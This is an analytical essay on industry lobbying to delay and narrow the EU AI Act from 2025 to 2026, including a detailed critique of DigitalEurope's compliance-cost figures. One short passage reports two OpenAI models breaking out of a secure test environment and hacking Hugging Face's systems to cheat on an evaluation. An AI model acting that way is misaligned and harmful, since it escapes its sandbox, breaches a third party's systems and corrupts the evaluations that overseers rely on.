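On 4 June 2025, DigitalEurope published a detailed plan for the AI Act in the AI paper of its *Digital simplification package* (2025). The paper proposed that each high-risk requirement apply automatically 12 months after its harmonised standard was published. In its example, a requirement whose standard was available on 2 July 2026 would apply from 2 July 2027. Standards were officially due in August 2025, but the committee writing them expected the first around mid-2026 and the full set no earlier than December 2026. A requirement whose standard was published in December 2026 would apply from December 2027, 16 months after the original date for most high-risk systems. Because each requirement would have its own start date, a company might have to meet one requirement months before another for the same system.

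The EU had set a precedent in 2020 when it postponed its Medical Devices Regulation by a year, partly because too few assessment bodies were ready. It extended the transition several times afterwards. DigitalEurope argued that an automatic rule would be better than a series of emergency delays.

When a standard is late, a company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate human oversight, and may have to redo its work once the standard arrives. But the standards are voluntary, and the paper acknowledged in a footnote that companies can show compliance in other ways, though at greater cost.

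The proposal's main flaw was that it set no final date, so if a standard never appeared, the requirement would never apply. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, but DigitalEurope wanted to delete that power too, believing it discouraged companies from investing in standards work. Together, the two changes would have let delays in standards committees, where industry takes part, postpone the law indefinitely.

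The paper also asked the EU to delete several other provisions:

- Providers would no longer register systems in a public EU database or in national ones. DigitalEurope said the databases were a security risk, and that registering systems which turn out not to be high-risk causes confusion.
- Organisations using high-risk systems would no longer carry out separate fundamental rights impact assessments. They would rely on the data protection assessments that the GDPR already requires, without notifying the authorities.
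- Authorities would lose access to source code, the instructions that programmers write. DigitalEurope feared leaks and saw a conflict with the EU's trade agreement with Japan.
- National authorities could no longer demand extra safeguards for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Some of these requests go further than the reasons given for them. The confusion over registration justifies exempting systems that are not high-risk, but it does not justify abolishing the database for those that are. The paper itself noted that fundamental rights assessments cover the whole AI system, while data protection assessments cover only the processing of personal data. A benefits agency could handle everyone's data lawfully and still use a system that treats disabled applicants unfairly. The Act allows national authorities to ask for source code only when other checks have failed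 or proved insufficient.

Besides asking for weaker supervision, DigitalEurope wanted the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, to become an independent body with supervisory powers across the EU. This could make enforcement more consistent. It also wanted an Industry Advisory Council that the office would have to consult.

The last major request concerned models already on the market. The Act gives developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. DigitalEurope wanted to exempt these models from everything except the copyright rules, unless a developer changed one so much that it became a distinct model. DigitalEurope argued in the paper that companies might otherwise withdraw old models, and that updates would soon bring most of them under the law anyway. Updates may do that for the leading models, but a model that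 its developer left unchanged would stay exempt indefinitely, however many products still relied on it.

### Who called for stopping the clock

On 6 June, two days after DigitalEurope's paper, Poland's digital minister of state, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act at a meeting of EU ministers, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was open to postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were not ready. The Czech government wanted a delay of at least two years.

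Industry took up the slogan. On 26 June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe, 2025), whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, called for "a bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention". It wanted the pause to cover the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply five weeks later. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, a German industry paper from July, used the same phrase and suggested postponing or easing digital rules until 36 months after standards became available, three times as long as DigitalEurope had proposed.

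On 3 July, nearly 50 company chiefs sent the Commission an open letter, headed "Stop the Clock", asking for a two-year halt to the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Philips among the signatories, but not DigitalEurope. Mistral signed too, although its chief executive had called the finished Act "perfectly manageable". Its signature weakens that remark as evidence that the law would not hurt European developers.

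That summer, Bonefeld-Dahl called for a delay to the Data Act rather than the AI Act. "A one-year delay is essential", she wrote on LinkedIn about the law's data-sharing duties, as Roccia reported for the IAPP in July. DigitalEurope's June paper on AI never uses the words "stop the clock", but its companion paper on data does, in a footnote that cites the EU's recent postponement of sustainability reporting as a precedent for delaying the Data Act. The Commission refused that delay too, and the Data Act applied from 12 September, according to CADE's *European Commission confirms no delay to Data Act*.

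The "stop the clock" label only loosely describes the position of Bonefeld-Dahl and DigitalEurope in 2025. The association had called for postponing the high-risk rules since November 2024, before the slogan caught on. But it tied the delay to standards rather than asking for a fixed pause, and its June paper asked for permanent exemptions for existing models, not a general postponement of the model rules. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) described the association's 2025 campaign as "leading industry calls for AI Act simplification".

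### The refusal in July

The Commission answered the company chiefs the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out a pause at a press briefing: "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". Caitlin Andrews, who reported the briefing for the IAPP, noted that another spokesperson had left "all options" open for the simplification package planned for the end of the year.

On 9 July, civil society groups including BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi urged three commissioners not to delay or reopen the Act. Stieffatre's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* gives the number of signatories as 43; Kroet's (2025) *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* gives it as more than 50. The groups wrote that simplification "should not be used to drive deregulation", especially without credible evidence that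 it was necessary. They feared that even limited changes would weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty.

Both sides appealed to legal certainty. Without standards, companies do not know exactly what the law will require, but moving the deadline also creates uncertainty and penalises those that prepared on time. Roccia pointed out that many organisations were already building programmes to govern their use of AI. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, found a delay acceptable but warned that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum it needs.

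### The model rules go ahead

On 10 July, the Commission received the final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which had been due in May. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, small businesses, academics and civil society groups. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models that pose a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must do so by other means.

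CCIA Europe complained that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Neither Bonefeld-Dahl nor DigitalEurope seems to have commented publicly when the Code came out. DigitalEurope's February 2026 paper mentions it neutrally in a footnote, as the document companies could rely on while the rules for AI models had no harmonised standards.

That footnote complicates DigitalEurope's case for delay. The model rules began on time without standards because the Commission had arranged a substitute, and common specifications could have filled the same role for high-risk systems. The parallel is imperfect because the model rules apply to relatively few developers, many with large legal teams, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of companies in very different sectors. Still, it suggests that there was an alternative to waiting for standards.

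The European Commission gave developers a year before it began enforcing the model rules for new models, and two years for existing ones. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff to check the world's most advanced models.

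A week or so earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. No customer had chosen a sensitive use for them, so rules based only on uses would hardly have applied to the incident.

### Pressure on the high-risk rules

On 16 September 2025, with standards for the high-risk rules still missing, Draghi joined the calls for a pause. At a conference marking a year since his report, he said that the high-risk stage should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks" (Markeviciute, 2025). His argument was weaker than DigitalEurope's, which was about the missing standards. It is easy to check whether a standard exists, and the standards will eventually arrive, but rules that nobody has to follow produce little evidence about their drawbacks.

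The Commission refused again on 22 September. Yvo Volman, its director for data, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). His wording did not rule out a delay to the high-risk rules alone.

Member states were divided over a pause. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reports that Denmark, which held the Council presidency, asked the others in a note dated 23 September whether the late standards could justify one. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, supported a pause. She told Agence Europe on 10 October that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed, and asked, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" That month, the civil liberties group Liberties urged the Commission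 to reject calls to stop the clock "out of hand" (*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*, 2025).

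## The AI omnibus and the argument over costs, November 2025–2026

On 19 November 2025, after months of refusing, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. Its AI omnibus set default dates of December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems, but would have let the Commission apply the rules sooner if it judged that companies had enough support to comply. The proposal was close to the link with standards that DigitalEurope had requested in June, but it also set final dates, which DigitalEurope's version lacked.

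In a statement from DigitalEurope (2025) that day, Bonefeld-Dahl called the wider simplification package, which also covered data and cybersecurity law, "a first concrete step". She wanted negotiators to refine how the AI Act treats AI in products that other rules already cover. DigitalEurope described the delays as necessary and well timed.

The statement also gave results from a survey of DigitalEurope's members. Only 8% felt positive about Europe's direction, down from 30% two years earlier, and 45% saw a worse business environment. Compliance costs had risen by an estimated 12% in a year. More than half of the members were looking for growth outside Europe, though successful exporters do that too. The survey shows the mood of companies that pay DigitalEurope to lobby for lighter rules, but it is poor evidence about the AI Act because the Act's high-risk duties had not begun.

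### Pass the delay first

By February 2026 DigitalEurope had changed tactics and wanted Parliament and Council to ask the Commission for a separate proposal containing only the delay, pass it quickly, and then take their time over the substance of the Act. "Rushing may secure a delay – but it will freeze unresolved problems for years", Bonefeld-Dahl said in DigitalEurope's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026).

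DigitalEurope's position paper, published the same day, makes a reasonable case about timing. Several standards would not arrive until late 2026 or 2027, and many member states had yet to appoint their enforcement authorities. In the previous parliamentary term, EU laws took about 20 months to negotiate on average, and the AI Act took 39. Lawmakers had only a few months to pass the omnibus before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply in August. The EU had set a precedent in 2025 by splitting a delay to its sustainability reporting rules from the reform of those rules. The Commission proposed that delay in February, and Parliament approved it in early April.

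But splitting the omnibus would also have shifted bargaining power from the Act's supporters to industry. While companies urgently needed the delay, supporters could ask for something in return. Once the delay was law, industry could have pressed for deeper cuts without facing a deadline.

DigitalEurope also dropped its request to tie the start date to standards. It still considered the link "conceptually sound", but it did not want the dates to depend on the Commission's judgment, so it asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. Other requests had little to do with missing standards. The association wanted a grace period for the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which had applied since February 2025, though it said many companies had already acted on it. It also wanted 12 months' grace for the transparency duties. These include telling people that they are dealing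 with an AI system, which chatbots can do without a technical code of practice, although marking AI-generated images may require one.

The paper's request on existing products could have had a longer-lasting effect than any delay. The Commission had explained in a recital, the non-binding introduction to a law, that once a company has sold one unit of an AI system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. DigitalEurope wanted this in the binding text because makers of vehicles, machines and medical devices certify a model rather than each unit. But the exemption would also let a company launch a machine in July 2028 and sell identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk rules.

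Parliament and Council kept the package together. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. DigitalEurope got the dates it wanted but not the separate law. The amendment also extended the Act by banning AI that produces non-consensual sexual images.

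### Section A or Section B

DigitalEurope's main substantive demand was to move all the product laws in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, on top of each product's own safety law. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission instead has to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law.

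Under Section A, for example, a company that makes an AI tool for reading X-rays must satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act, and the outside body that checks the device must be qualified for both. Under Section B, the company would follow only the medical device rules, and AI requirements would apply only after the Commission had added them to those rules.

DigitalEurope's best argument is the shortage of qualified assessors. In June 2025, DigitalEurope (2025) cited an estimate from TEAM-NB, an association of medical device assessors, that only about 20 of the 44 bodies approved to check medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. If the rest stay out, manufacturers will compete for fewer assessors. The Commission strengthened DigitalEurope's case in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a package on health law. DigitalEurope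 asked why machinery and radio equipment, which also have established safety laws and limited assessment capacity, should be treated differently.

The move would weaken protection. Sector laws mostly deal with physical safety and were written for conventional products, so they may not require a company to check whether a diagnostic tool works worse for some groups of patients. The Commission would have to update each law separately, and some sectors could wait years longer than others. DigitalEurope's conditions would have made this worse by capping protection without setting a deadline for any of it. In its 2025 brief, DigitalEurope wanted the Commission to add AI requirements "when necessary", and in its February paper it wanted to forbid sector rules from going beyond the AI Act.

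Bonefeld-Dahl argues that the existing rules work. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (13 March 2026), she wrote that there had been "no red flags in these sectors to date" and that lawmakers could close gaps as they appeared. The lack of red flags is weak evidence for AI safety functions, because the article describes many of these companies as still "keen to ride the AI revolution". She also wrote that Europe has 2.2 million manufacturers and 38,000 makers of medical devices, with 30 million jobs between them. Most of those companies don't sell high-risk AI, so the figures are a poor guide to how many would benefit from the move.

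### What a 50-person company would pay

The March article also contains Bonefeld-Dahl's fullest case that the Act costs too much. She cites two studies and DigitalEurope's 2025 brief for her main figures. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimated the costs of the planned law. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), written for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, includes interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI.

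| Figure in the article | Source she gives |
|---|---|
| €320,000 in initial costs for a 50-person company | Renda and colleagues |
| €600,000 as the upper estimate of those costs | Kilian and colleagues |
| Up to €150,000 a year afterwards | None |
| Up to 40% of profits | None |
| €3.3 billion a year in total | DigitalEurope's brief |
| 20% less investment in AI | None |
| €31 billion, in the headline only | None |

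The first figure is the top of a range. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 to bring one high-risk product to market, including the first year's upkeep. That range is for a company without a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for controlling design, testing, changes and complaints. For a company that already has one, the estimate is €159,000 to €202,000.

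Even that range includes €62,400 for an employee to oversee the system. Renda and colleagues noted that a company with an existing quality system would already be paying for this oversight. Without the €62,400, the extra cost is about €97,000 to €140,000, less than half of Bonefeld-Dahl's lowest figure.

She applied the €320,000 to companies that make AI tools for machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to have a quality management system, and many machinery makers have one too. The estimate was for companies starting from nothing, and these are some of the least likely to be doing so. It would fit a start-up that sells exam-scoring software much better, but moving Annex I products to Section B would not help that start-up, because its product falls under Annex III. In their interviews, Kilian and colleagues found that companies in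 regulated sectors such as healthcare seemed better placed to adapt than those in education, which had no comparable experience. The overlap is still a real problem, because even experienced healthcare companies found it hard to fit the AI Act together with the medical device rules.

The €600,000 figure combines amounts from different companies. In a footnote, Bonefeld-Dahl adds €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. In the study, legal technology firms reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000, a medical technology company estimated the cost of certification, and other AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff. The legal technology firms' annual costs may well include staff already. Two of the three amounts are also annual costs, not initial ones, so adding a further €150,000 a year counts some of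 the upkeep twice.

A day before her article appeared, 45 industry associations had explained the same €600,000 differently. Their *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry and others, listed about €100,000 for staff, over €200,000 for certification, and 10–20% of management's time. To reach €600,000, that share of management's time would have to be worth nearly €300,000, so a 50-person company would have to spend at least €1.5 million a year on its managers.

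The associations attributed the €150,000 in yearly costs to the Commission's analysis. Renda and colleagues estimated upkeep at €71,400 a year, for the oversight employee and a €9,000 audit. That may be too low, because they left out lawyers and consultants, whom many companies expected to need, and the sales a company loses while it waits for approval. Kilian and colleagues estimated from their interviews that compliance costs €100,000 to €300,000 a year. A yearly cost of €150,000 is therefore plausible for some companies, though the interviews were few and Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems.

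The claim about profits depends on how much profit a company makes. The joint statement estimates that the €600,000 cost would reduce profit by 30–40%, which implies an annual profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. The estimate compares one year's profit with a cost that the company mostly pays once. If the same company then paid €71,400 a year, it would lose at most 5% of its profit, or at most 10% if it paid €150,000 a year.

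### The costs for the whole economy

Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that DigitalEurope "estimates" the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, but DigitalEurope's 2025 brief took that figure from the 2021 study. There, it is the highest estimate for the global AI industry in 2025, assuming that 10% of AI products are high-risk. For Europe, Renda and colleagues estimated €726 million, or €1.45 billion with conformity assessments. Their forecasts predate the generative AI boom, so the European total could be higher, but calculating it would require a new estimate rather than the worldwide one. Even €3.3 billion is less than 6% of the €60.2 billion a year that her article attributes to cybersecurity rules.

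The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which the magazine's editors may have written. It matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry American think tank. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The investment figure matches Bonefeld-Dahl's unsourced 20%. According to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’ from US* (2021), the report also found a 40% fall in profits.

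CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the 2021 cost study, objected to Mueller's use of it. The study assumed that an average AI product costs €170,000 to develop and that complying with the five main requirements would add €29,277, or about 17%. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) says that Mueller had probably multiplied this 17% by the highest forecast for all AI investment in Europe. That calculation was wrong because only high-risk systems have to meet the requirements, and because most companies already do part of what the law asks, such as testing whether a system is accurate. CEPS concluded that the result "grossly exaggerates the cost of the AI Act".

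The size of the error depends on how much AI investment goes into high-risk systems. If the share is 10% and compliance adds 17% to the cost of those systems, the average cost increase across all AI investment is 1.7%. Renda and colleagues estimate that conformity assessments add another 13.5%, which would bring the average to about 3%. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that 10–20% of AI companies develop high-risk systems, and at 20% the average would be only about 6%. A cost increase can reduce investment by more than the amount spent on compliance, but a 20% fall would need much more explanation.

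In partial defence of his figure, Mueller told the reporter quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that it included the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already had such systems. Mueller was right that the cost is real for newcomers, and CEPS agreed that it matters for small firms. But his estimate covered the whole economy, and newcomers are only part of it. The dispute has since been settled, because the costs were supposed to build up by 2025 and no high-risk duty had taken effect by then.

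The article's largest figure for compliance costs, about €500 billion a year, refers to EU regulation as a whole. Bonefeld-Dahl explained how DigitalEurope had calculated it in a footnote to *Europe's problem is not tech innovation, it is scalability* (January 2026). The association started from an estimate of €150 billion for 2014, which it credits to Draghi, and assumed that costs had grown every year since by 12%, the increase its members reported for a single year. In an earlier survey, from October 2024, 109 members had reported an increase of 13% over five years, or about 2.5% a year. At that rate, the €150 billion would have grown to just under €200 billion by 2025. Bonefeld-Dahl used both the €500 billion and the 13% in her March article, although they contradict each other.

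### The safety camera and the 300 apps

Bonefeld-Dahl also described two projects in the article, without naming the companies. In the first, animals kept triggering the light barriers that protect people from a manufacturer's machines, stopping production at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require, including more documentation, evidence on bias, security testing and monitoring after launch.

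The camera would have controlled whether a machine keeps running when something approaches it, and a worker could lose an arm if it made a mistake. Evidence on bias here means checking that the camera also recognises someone who is crouching, using a wheelchair or wearing dark clothes. Any serious safety law would require such tests, so a move to Section B should not remove them. One item on the manufacturer's list, the data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

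The camera may also not have been high-risk. A safety component falls under Annex I only if the product's own law requires an outside check. The EU's new machinery law requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it is debatable whether that covers a camera whose software stays fixed after training. The case therefore gives more support to DigitalEurope's complaint that the rules are hard to interpret than to its claim that they are too strict.

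The other project was a platform on which employees of a large European carmaker built about 300 small AI apps a week. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that the Act "can mean" that each app counts as a new generative AI model and needs its own documentation. In its 2025 brief, DigitalEurope had written that this risk arose for any app that "incorporates company data or tweaks prompts".

The Act distinguishes between a model and a system built on it, and editing a prompt or giving a model a company document to read does not modify the model. The Commission clarified the position in guidelines in July 2025, eight months before Bonefeld-Dahl's article appeared. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building an app to summarise documents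 does not involve modification on that scale. An app that ranks job applicants could still be high-risk, but only because of what it is used for.
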